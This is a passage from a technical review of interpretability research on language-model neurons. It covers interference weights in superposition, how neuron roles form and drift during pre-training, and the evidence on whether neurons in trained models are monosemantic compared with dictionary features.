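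Of the four reasons, only the count of live components rests on measurements of a trained model, but one component can serve several features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives the example of two features that a network has to multiply by two. If h = x₁ − x₂ stores both, doubling h doubles both. A single weight then serves both features, and a method that looks for the simplest components would probably count it once. Some features could therefore share neurons even if a model has fewer components than neurons. Counting the entries of a learned dictionary does not settle the question either, because researchers choose the dictionary's size in advance.

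More direct measurements of neurons provide some support for Linsefors. For example, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

### Weights that interference creates

When features overlap in the residual stream, the connections between them overlap too. A virtual weight is the effect of one feature on another through everything between them, calculated by multiplying the matrices along the way. Some virtual weights exist only because the features had to share dimensions. Researchers at Anthropic call these interference weights.

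Olah and colleagues studied interference weights in a network that passes 100 features through 20 dimensions and reconstructs them. The virtual weight between two different features is the dot product of their directions. This interference weight should ideally be zero, because each feature should affect only itself. But if all 100 directions have length 1, the squares of these dot products must average at least 0.04, so a typical interference weight is about 0.2 in size, however long training lasts.

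Interference weights can be defined in two ways. The first definition takes the difference between the observed weight and the weight that a network without compression would have. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. The two definitions can give different results, since a weight can be larger than ideal and still be useful.

Olah and colleagues trained the network twice from different random starts to see which weights training determines. After short training, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the useful weights matched perfectly, and the interference weights became more regular but still differed between the networks. In a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights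 overlapped in size, so deleting the smallest weights would not separate the two kinds. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat all these results as preliminary.

### Interference in a small language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same effect in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and computer code. The model has 1,024 ReLU neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalization, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The model's 2.9 million parameters produced 331 million virtual weights.

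In one example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The current token and its position gave the highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the feed-forward layer to "ATION". All three also gave "E" a fairly high score, and their scores for wrong tokens did not reinforce one another.

The largest direct virtual weight from the input token "IN" promotes the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Because this weight doesn't pass through any neuron, it demonstrates interference in the residual stream, as Linsefors would expect, but is not evidence that features share neurons.

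Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness measures how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that affects the score of a single output token j, it is

½ w² · average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

where s is the strength of the weight's input and p_j is the probability that the model gives to token j. A weight of 2 with an input of 1 contributes 0.5 to this average when p_j is 0.5, but only 0.0002 when p_j is 0.0001. A large weight can thus be ineffective because other parts of the model keep its target improbable. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

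A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove it. For the same kind of weight, removal changes the loss on one token by

log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · [j is the correct token]

where the bracket is again 1 if true and 0 if not. Suppose sw is 2 and p_j is 0.1. When j is wrong, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.09, and when j is right, removal raises it by 1.91. If these values stayed the same on every token, the weight would be helpful overall as long as j was correct more than about 4.5% of the time. The weight to "utions" is harmful because its target is never correct.

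Helpfulness tests interference more directly, but it takes a lot of computation to measure for weights that do not lead straight to an output. Turner and colleagues therefore used effectiveness to decide which weights to remove from the whole model, which started with a loss of 3.38.

| Share of virtual weights removed, least effective first | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
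| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing 99% of the virtual weights did serious damage, even though it left about as many as the original model has parameters. Pruning by effectiveness worked far better than removing the smallest weights first. Even so, the 15% of weights remaining in the last row number about 50 million, far too many for anyone to read as a description of the model. The authors suspect that a different set of features would allow a shorter description.

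### Why training leaves harmful weights in place

Harmful weights were common, but their effects were small. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and roughly 40% were harmful, although many effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. The most effective weights were almost all helpful, and in each group the most effective helpful weight had at least about ten times the effect of any harmful one.

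Gradient descent explains this pattern fairly well. When "utions" is wrong, the derivative of the loss with respect to its score is p_j, the probability the model gave it. If that probability is 0.0001, the correction to the weight is ten thousand times smaller than for a confident mistake. A spurious feature persists because few training examples contradict it, whereas every occurrence of "IN" contradicts the weight to "utions" but produces only a tiny error.

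Training also can't change one virtual weight in isolation. The direct weight from "IN" to "utions" is the dot product of two vectors, one for each token, and both vectors also determine thousands of other virtual weights. A training step that reduces the harmful weight therefore changes those too. There are more than 100 virtual weights for every parameter, so some harmful ones can remain because removing them would damage more important connections.

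It is unclear how many of the harmful virtual weights would disappear with further training. Turner and colleagues measured the model only at its final checkpoint, after a single pass through about 98 million tokens without weight decay, when the loss was still falling. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model for longer, and interference persisted even after the useful weights had settled, which suggests that some would remain here too. Scoring the same virtual weights at several checkpoints would show whether training slowly removes the harmful ones or only keeps their effects small.

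## How neurons' roles form during language-model pre-training

Much of a language model's internal structure forms early in pre-training, the long stage in which the model learns to predict text. Researchers can see this in checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, which some developers publish. It is less clear whether neurons keep their early roles. One small group of neurons that matters for grammar becomes distinct early and then changes relatively little. In a model trained on code, however, the neurons that responded most to a given piece of syntax were still changing after two trillion tokens.

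### Word statistics first, features later

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, studied two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Of the 154 public checkpoints of each model, they used 32: all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. They followed dictionary features rather than neurons, using a crosscoder, a learned dictionary that describes several checkpoints with one shared list of features. For each token x, the crosscoder takes the middle-layer vector a_s(x) from every checkpoint s, computes a single set of feature activations f(x), and reconstructs all the vectors from it:

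f(x) = σ(Σ_s E_s a_s(x) + b)

a_s(x) ≈ D_s f(x) + c_s

Here σ keeps the feature activations sparse, and the crosscoder learns the matrices E_s and D_s and the biases b and c_s. Each feature has one column in every D_s. Training penalizes long columns, so a column stays close to zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help. The column's length at a checkpoint therefore shows how strongly that checkpoint contains the feature.

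Some features, mostly for specific tokens, existed before training and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Features that detect the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that depend on wider context mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, with a moderate correlation of 0.31 across 100 features that a language model rated for complexity.

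The loss had already fallen steeply before most features formed. During this early period, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and the loss approached the lowest level possible using those frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues call this the statistical learning phase and the period after it the feature learning phase. This order fits the evidence that transformers learn frequent word pairs before predictions that need more context. However, a crosscoder is designed to find sparse features, so it may miss structure that is spread over many dimensions early in training.

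Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied the same method to four checkpoints each of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B in *Crosscoding Through Time*. They measured how much each feature helped the model choose a verb that agrees with its subject. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% after 128 million tokens to over 90% after 4 billion. Features that mattered after 1 billion tokens included detectors for word fragments, such as "ans" in "vans". A feature for plural nouns that refer to people was most important at 4 billion tokens, and a feature for nouns formed from verbs was most important at 286 billion. In OLMo, accuracy mostly leveled off after 33 billion tokens, but the middle-layer activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

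Neither study shows which neurons produce a feature. A dictionary entry can stay the same while one neuron stops writing the feature and another starts. Ge and colleagues found that most features turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions around step 1,000 and kept rotating slowly afterwards. If a neuron's read vector matches one of these features, the vector has to rotate with the feature or the match weakens.

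### A group of neurons that matters for grammar

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tracked neurons in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They recorded each neuron's input to the activation function, w · x, on Wikipedia text and rescaled these values to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then measured how much the values differed from a bell curve using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the values would have to move to form that curve. In each model's second feed-forward layer, they selected the 1% of neurons with the largest distance at the end of training and traced them back through earlier checkpoints.

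The group became distinct within about 25,000 steps, or 50 billion tokens. Over the same period, the models became more accurate on TSE, a test of whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Between checkpoints 10,000 steps apart, the group's weights changed faster than the layer's average early in training and more slowly later.

Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation does not show that the neurons contribute to grammar. To test this, Kong and colleagues set only the negative inputs of the top 5% of these neurons to zero at successive checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. This caused more grammatical errors at checkpoints where the group was more distinct. They found little or no such trend when they did the same to random neurons, or to enough ordinary neurons to harm overall prediction equally. The model therefore came to depend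 on the group for grammar as the neurons specialized.

Negative inputs can carry information because Pythia uses GELU, which turns an input of −0.5 into about −0.15 and an input of −3 into about −0.004. One neuron in Pythia-1.4B strongly separates tokens such as "for" and "the", although its input vectors for them are similar. In eight of the ten token pairs it separated most, both inputs to the activation function were negative.

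Kong and colleagues chose the group at the end of training, so it leaves out any neurons that helped with grammar early on and later stopped. They also measured weight change relative to the rest of the layer, so the group may still have been changing late in training, but less than other neurons. A neuron's inputs can also keep an unusual distribution even if the tokens it separates change.

### Following a single unit

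A feature is easier to follow through training if it stays in one place. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, changed the transformer to encourage this. After every layer except the last two, their model keeps only the 64 largest entries of the vector it passes on and sets the rest to zero. The units they followed are entries of this vector, not feed-forward neurons.

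They measured how selective a unit is with token entropy. If p_d is the share of the unit's average response that goes to token d, the entropy is

H = −Σ_d p_d log p_d

In trained 24-layer models with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the sparse layers had an average entropy of 6 to 7, which is the entropy of a unit that responds equally to about 400 to 1,100 tokens. The early layers of ordinary models had values of 9.3 to 9.5, which correspond to more than 10,000 tokens.

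The most selective units became more selective over training. During the first 1,000 steps, unit 894 responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly every layer. Raising its value in layer 22 made the trained model write more about work and machinery.

The architecture accounts for part of this. Takahashi and colleagues phased in the limit of 64 entries over the first 20% of training, which would make units more selective even if they learned nothing. The restricted models also performed worse. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, the smaller 24-layer model scored 31%, compared with 56% for an ordinary model of the same depth and vector length. The experiment shows that a single unit can specialize gradually when the architecture favors specialization, but ordinary neurons may develop differently.

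### How a neuron might grow into related features

Cammarata proposes that ordinary neurons often acquire several features through recursive generalization. A neuron learns one feature, then comes to detect a related one, and from there others. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who examined only the finished neuron might think that "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

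A plausible but not established explanation for this is the way a single neuron updates. A neuron that detects "iy" already fires on "diy". If its write vector helps to predict the next words there, gradient descent moves its read vector towards everything present in the input, including signs that the text is about home repairs. The neuron then starts to fire on similar passages, some of which contain "do it yourself".

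Cammarata's evidence comes from watching individual neurons grow during training, and the essay reports that the pattern held everywhere Cammarata had looked. In one test, Cammarata retrained the image model InceptionV1 with its original architecture, tracked the neurons that were hardest to understand, and found that they had grown into neighboring concepts. The essay presents the idea as a working hypothesis.

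Recursive generalization makes several predictions that arbitrary sharing does not:

- A neuron's new feature should resemble one that it already has, so "diy" should come before "do it yourself".
- Similar groups of features should appear when training starts from different random weights. If sharing is arbitrary, many groupings are about equally good, so they should differ between runs.
- A smaller network should have neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars instead of several for different types, rather than neurons that combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata reports this pattern in image models that differed in size by a factor of 300.

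Individual examples are weak evidence, because someone who knows which features a neuron has can usually find a connection between them. A controlled test would need randomly chosen neurons, closely spaced checkpoints, and a measure of relatedness fixed in advance. It would compare each feature a neuron gains with equally common features it could have gained. It would also need to account for how often the features occur together, because superposition favors sharing a neuron between features that rarely co-occur, even when their meanings are related. The most informative test would change the training data, for example by removing "diy". If "diy" connects "iy" to "do it yourself", a neuron that responds to "iy" should then be less likely to start responding to "do it yourself".

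### When behavior settles but neurons do not

Recursive generalization describes how a neuron gains features. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, asked whether neurons keep their features. The study used 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, taken between 4 billion and 2 trillion training tokens. It covered 169 elements of Python, such as "for" loops and the function "len".

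For each element, Wilam measured how much more strongly each of the model's 147,456 gated neurons responded to it than to the same word in another role, such as in a comment. The 5% of neurons with the largest difference (7,373) are the element's carriers. When Wilam repeated the measurement at the same checkpoint with different prompts, the two sets of carriers overlapped by 84%, so a change of about 16% between checkpoints can be noise.

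For 16 of the 169 elements, Python's grammar requires a particular token to follow, such as the colon at the end of "for x in y:". The loss on these tokens reached its lowest level within the first 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training, but the carriers of all 169 elements kept changing throughout training. At around the 84-billion-token point, 40% of an element's carriers were replaced over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, not counting noise. Near the end of training, the figure was still 30%.

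Wilam then removed the carriers of the 16 elements to see how much the model depended on them. The table shows how much more this raised the loss than removing a random set of the same size.

| Checkpoint | Carriers removed | Extra rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens | Current set | 0.06 |
| 84 billion tokens | Current set | 0.25 |
| 2 trillion tokens | Current set | 0.40 |
| 2 trillion tokens | Set from 84 billion tokens | 0.14 |

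The model came to depend more on its current carriers even as the set changed. By the end, only 14% of the neurons that were carriers at 84 billion tokens were still in the set, and Wilam could not distinguish the effect of removing the old set from that of removing random neurons. But 57% of the neurons that left a set came back at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% of comparable neurons outside the set. Each element therefore seems to have a lasting pool of suitable neurons, and the ones that respond most strongly change over time.

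These results weaken the idea that training gives each neuron a fixed role. A description of a neuron in the finished model may not fit the same neuron earlier in training, even if the model behaved the same way then. But a carrier is not necessarily specialized, because each of the 169 sets contains 5% of all neurons, so the average neuron belongs to about eight sets. Strong responses also change, since no element's carriers settled even when Wilam counted only the top 1%.

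Some specialized neurons may still keep their roles. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), cited by Wilam, tracked subject-verb agreement in Pythia. The number of neurons involved fell from 555 to a few dozen, most of which persisted. This is closer to what Kong and colleagues found. The studies selected neurons in different ways, so the same model could have both a stable core and a changing wider group.

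### Why the carriers might keep changing

Wilam considers five causes. The best supported is that many sets of neurons can do the same job and training noise moves the weights between them. This would explain why the model's predictions remain stable and why neurons return. In the one layer Wilam measured, the weights moved a shorter distance than they would have through independent random steps, and the difference grew during training, as if the weights were wandering within a shrinking region.

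A theory of two-layer networks predicts that neurons for common inputs should change more slowly, but Wilam found no such relationship. A falling learning rate might also slow the changes. OpenCoder's main training used a constant rate. The carriers of all 169 elements changed more slowly in a separate final stage with a falling rate, but the training data also changed, so it is unclear whether the rate or the data caused the slowdown. To separate the two effects, Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant rate and once with a falling one.

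Wilam also tested a version of Cammarata's idea in which a neuron that leaves one element's set begins to respond more to related elements. Departing neurons seemed to move towards elements that shared a token with the old one 41% to 77% more often than chance, but the prompts could produce this pattern. Prompts for the "for" loop often included "range", for instance, so neurons that respond to "range" could be counted as carriers of the loop. When Wilam left out the affected pairs, this movement was less frequent than chance.

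This is weak evidence against recursive generalization. The remaining pairs still shared tokens in their prompts, so the test could not distinguish the effect of related meanings from that of overlapping text. The test was also designed to detect neurons that lose one feature as they gain another, but in Cammarata's account, a neuron can keep its first feature.

### Copying before suppression

The parts of a model that influence a task can also develop at different times, which can make the model temporarily worse at it. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences that mention two names and then repeat one, so that the next word should be the other name. For example, "Mary" should follow "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They used Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Each model has 154 checkpoints, and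 the main analysis used checkpoints 1,000 steps apart around an early drop in accuracy. They also trained another 160-million-parameter model, with checkpoints every 50 steps around the drop.

The researchers measured accuracy as how often a model scored "Mary" above "John", where chance is 50%. In the smallest public model, accuracy fell to 32% at step 2,000 and later rose to nearly 100%, while the loss on ordinary text kept falling. Accuracy also fell below 50% in nine other training runs at this size, to an average of 28%. At the low point, neither name was the model's top prediction, which fits the earlier finding that Pythia-1B initially predicts "the" in such sentences.

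Dahiya and Blondin attribute the drop to an imbalance between copying and suppression in the attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Early in training, some heads raise the score of the repeated name, "John". When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name, the preference shifted towards "Mary" in all the models tested. When they changed the name that these heads read, the heads raised the new name's score instead, which shows that these heads copy names.

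In the trained models, another head lowers the repeated name's score. In the smallest model, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. To test whether weak suppression contributed to the errors, Dahiya and Blondin copied the fully trained head's weights into the model at its low point. In the table, a positive score difference means the model gave the correct name a higher score.

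| Model | Score difference at the low point | With the trained head | Accuracy with the trained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.75 | +0.85 | 69% |
| 410 million | −0.70 | +1.88 | 89% |
| 1 billion | −0.54 | +0.98 | 81% |

The transplanted head closed 35% to 68% of the gap to the fully trained model, so suppression by this head is an important part of the recovery, but not all of it.

This causal evidence is about attention heads, not individual feed-forward neurons. Feed-forward layers seem to play some part. In five Pythia models, replacing the first feed-forward layer's output with its output for a sentence without a repeated name also improved the early preference. But this test replaced the whole layer's output, so it does not show which neurons were involved.

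The experiments also do not explain why copying develops before suppression. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once the model can copy the repeated name, or that the order may come from the training data. There is some reason to expect the first explanation, because gradient descent barely corrects a wrong token that is already improbable, as with the harmful weight from "IN" to "utions". It would therefore do little to suppress "John" until something makes "John" likely. Researchers could test this by delaying copying during training and checking whether suppression also develops later.

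## What neurons respond to after training

Researchers disagree about whether training leaves each neuron in a language model with one role. In 2023 many concluded that neurons were too mixed to study individually, but several groups argued in 2026 that most neurons in current models have one main job. Their evidence from transformers is strongest for a neuron's largest activations. The answer also depends on whether one judges a neuron by what makes it fire or by what it writes to the residual stream.

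### Why researchers turned away from neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. That same year, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

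Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead. When they replaced the neurons' activations with a reconstruction from 4,096 dictionary features, the model kept 79% of the loss reduction that the feed-forward layer provides. Many of the features were much easier to describe than the neurons, and much of the field adopted learned dictionaries.

Early comparisons with dictionary features put neurons at a disadvantage. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* points out that a dictionary feature has a learned threshold that removes its weak activations, while all of a neuron's weak activations count against its score. Dictionary features still scored better than neurons in the same tests after the researchers removed the threshold, so the threshold did not explain the whole difference.

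### Counting a neuron's jobs

Cammarata treats a gated neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

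The models, the tools and the unit of counting all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the rise does not measure how much neurons have improved. The unit matters because a neuron with positive activations for one topic and negative activations for another has two clean poles, even though the neuron as a whole responds to two unrelated topics.

The figure also depends on how many weak activations one includes. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected to Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic that responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Including weaker activations adds to the number of things a neuron responds to, though the additions are mostly related. The figure also depends on what counts as one thing, for example whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two.

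Tool errors can make a neuron look more mixed than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because Cammarata's tool used only the text before each activation, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by strong activations. Cammarata warns against treating any such score as precise, and inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to test the 90% claim.

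Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the effect of weak activations. They gave a language model ten text excerpts that activate one neuron pole and ten that activate another, then asked which pole a further excerpt belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when all excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations. The claim that most neurons have one job is therefore much better supported for strong activations than for weak ones.

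### Descriptions that predict when a neuron fires

Tigges and colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do, since a description can sound convincing without being accurate. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model in which removing most of the weak activations had little effect on the loss.

To find what a neuron does, researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later neurons use its output. They then grouped these small circuits into modes, each corresponding to one computational role. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron that fires on texts about several topics has only one mode if the same circuit is active in all of them.

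AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated activations in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that such a test could repair at all.
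- The agents wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

A description can pass the first test fairly easily when the text is random. The research group EleutherAI notes that randomly chosen counterexamples reveal little about whether a description is too broad. Suppose a neuron detects "Colorado" but its description is "US states". Few random passages mention any state, so the description would do well. Only passages about other states, such as Utah or Texas, would expose the mistake.

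Strong activations are also rare, so even an accurate judge can flag mostly passages that don't activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time, both when it fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron. Simulation is a more demanding test because it requires using the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token, but it covers only strong activations.

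A description can also miss a job that rarely appears in the sampled text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that the results depend on which prompts researchers choose, while a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate model behavior in unexpected situations. Tigges and colleagues themselves describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare mode for tornadoes. Writing new text that activates a neuron does not fully solve this problem, because agents who start from a description will tend to look for the job it mentions.

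### What neurons should be compared with

High interpretability scores are evidence that neurons are meaningful units only if arbitrary alternatives score lower. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that neurons in image models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

Networks with random weights are another useful comparison because they have learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that, in many settings, sparse autoencoders got similar automated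 scores whether they were applied to a trained Pythia model or a random one.

Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines in their analysis of modes, but their 95% and 73% figures are for neurons only. These figures show that the descriptions are informative, not that neurons are better units than arbitrary directions.

Arora and colleagues provide a comparison of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest set of neurons that makes the model choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Researchers call such a set, with the connections between its members, a circuit. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages and measured

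faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the correct verb's score minus the wrong verb's, measured with only the circuit intact, with every neuron set to its average activation, and in the full model. If m were 4.8, 1 and 5 in these three cases, faithfulness would be 0.95. They also checked that setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages removes the preference for the correct verb.

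About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. The model has 458,752 neurons. Circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller at the same level of faithfulness.

Earlier comparisons had mostly used the entries of the layer's output vector as the "neurons", and circuits built from these were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the actual neurons. Both describe the same layer, but the activation function acts on each neuron separately, and no comparable operation acts on individual output entries. This difference in size is good evidence that neurons are not an arbitrary set of axes. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

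Even if a circuit is small, its neurons may have other jobs. A neuron that helps with verbs might also respond to Korean text, and testing it only on sentences built from a few English templates would miss that response.

### What makes a neuron fire and what it writes

Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic judged neurons mainly by what they add to the residual stream. Their "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds that name both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who sorted the texts that activate it would find two unrelated subjects, computer security and the Bible, even though its output does the same job in both. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

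It makes sense that some neurons have varied inputs and a consistent output, because the update to a neuron's read vector depends on whether its write vector would reduce the error. If adding "John" reduces the error in two otherwise unrelated contexts, the gradient strengthens the neuron's response to both.

Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output with the J-lens, a method that translates a vector inside the model into the concepts it represents. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This does not mean that 99% of neurons have only one function, because a neuron might promote one concept with positive activations and another with negative ones without ever adding both at once. The test also provides little evidence about whether a person could predict when the neuron fires.

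The J-lens averages over many positions in text to estimate how a change in an internal vector affects later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt this average, and they propose a version that mostly discards them. Even without this noise, the average describes a vector's typical effect, which can differ from its effect in a particular sentence.

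Shone and Dunlap also addressed the objection that concepts change form from one layer to the next, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

Predicting when a neuron will be active requires knowing what makes it fire, but predicting what the model will do as a result requires knowing what the neuron writes and how later layers use it. The modes of Tigges and colleagues combine these two ways of judging a neuron, which is one reason their counts are not directly comparable with those of Shone and Dunlap.

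### Facts spread over many neurons

A model can store a fact across many neurons even if each neuron has a clear role. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still interpret how the model recalls it.

A neuron with one job can contribute to several facts, and several neurons can support the same fact, so a fact is easier to explain than to remove. For example, switching off the "John" neuron might weaken the model's answer about the fourth Gospel, but other neurons would probably still support that answer, and the model might get worse at naming John the Ripper.

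### Neurons inside learned dictionaries

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and found that many of the features that fire most often are close copies of neurons. This suggests that neurons are not hopelessly mixed, because if they were, a learned dictionary should find features that look quite different from them.

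To compare the two, they first had to give each gated neuron pole a single read direction. For large positive inputs, SiLU(z) is close to z, so the neuron's activation is approximately a product, which one can rewrite as a difference of squares:

(w_gate · x)(w_up · x) = ¼[((w_gate + w_up) · x)² − ((w_gate − w_up) · x)²]

A neuron has strong positive activations when the input x points along w_gate + w_up, and strong negative ones when x points along w_gate − w_up. A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with those of the same neuron. Random directions in a model with 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

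The table gives the results two thirds of the way through several models.

| Model | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% |

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but fire more than ten times as often as other features on average. They are rare in early layers, possibly because neurons there are more mixed. Their share of the dictionary rises in the Gemma models largely because larger models have more neurons, while the dictionaries all have the same number of entries.

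A dictionary feature that matches a neuron is more selective than the neuron itself. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical feature fired about a third as often as its matching neuron, and in a subset of the same contexts. Dictionary features therefore look cleaner partly because they have a higher threshold, and one can also apply a higher threshold to the neuron.

To find which features reflect the model rather than the training of the dictionary, Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had a million entries, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and about half of those were neuron features. In most of the smaller dictionaries, neuron features were a clear majority of the matches.

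They also measured how well each transcoder reproduces the layer's response to small changes in its input. In Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's response had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real one. The neuron features alone did just as well, while the other features together reached only about 0.05. This test suits neuron features because the layer's real response is exactly a sum of one term per neuron. But a feature that captured a real combination of several neurons should also have contributed something.

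The share of neuron features depends heavily on how researchers train the dictionary. In the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained for Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up only 13% to 25% of activations, under a slightly stricter threshold. When they started the features at the neurons' directions, 92% still resembled a neuron after training, compared with 11% from a random start. So a dictionary full of neuron features doesn't independently prove that neurons are the right units. The agreement between separately trained dictionaries is stronger evidence, because nothing in their training directed them toward the same neurons.

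### Features that match no single neuron

Some concepts appear in dictionaries but not in individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they picked the neuron and the transcoder feature that best distinguished it from similar text. The passage that activated each most strongly contained the word pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons.

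The neurons had distinguished the pairs well by the usual accuracy score. A neuron can thus carry information about "social security" without being specialized for it. Neurons did better in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a model with many small experts, where the figure was 20.1%. Having more neurons may allow more specific ones, although the way the router sorts tokens could also contribute.

In another example, three neurons in layer 22 were active when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", and each also responded to other things. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. On the texts where such a feature was active, a neuron's activations formed a group clearly separate from its other activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that some neurons really are polysemantic and that dictionaries can separate their functions. Tigges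 and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

It is less certain that the model itself uses these combined features. Most features without a matching neuron did not reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the dictionary, and in one of their two training setups many had barely moved from their random starting directions. But in the other setup, most active features moved far from their starting directions, and a substantial number reappeared without matching any neuron. The study deals mainly with strong activations in dense models, so it does not establish how much information lies in weak activations or in combinations of hundreds of neurons.

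### What a finished neuron reveals about its training

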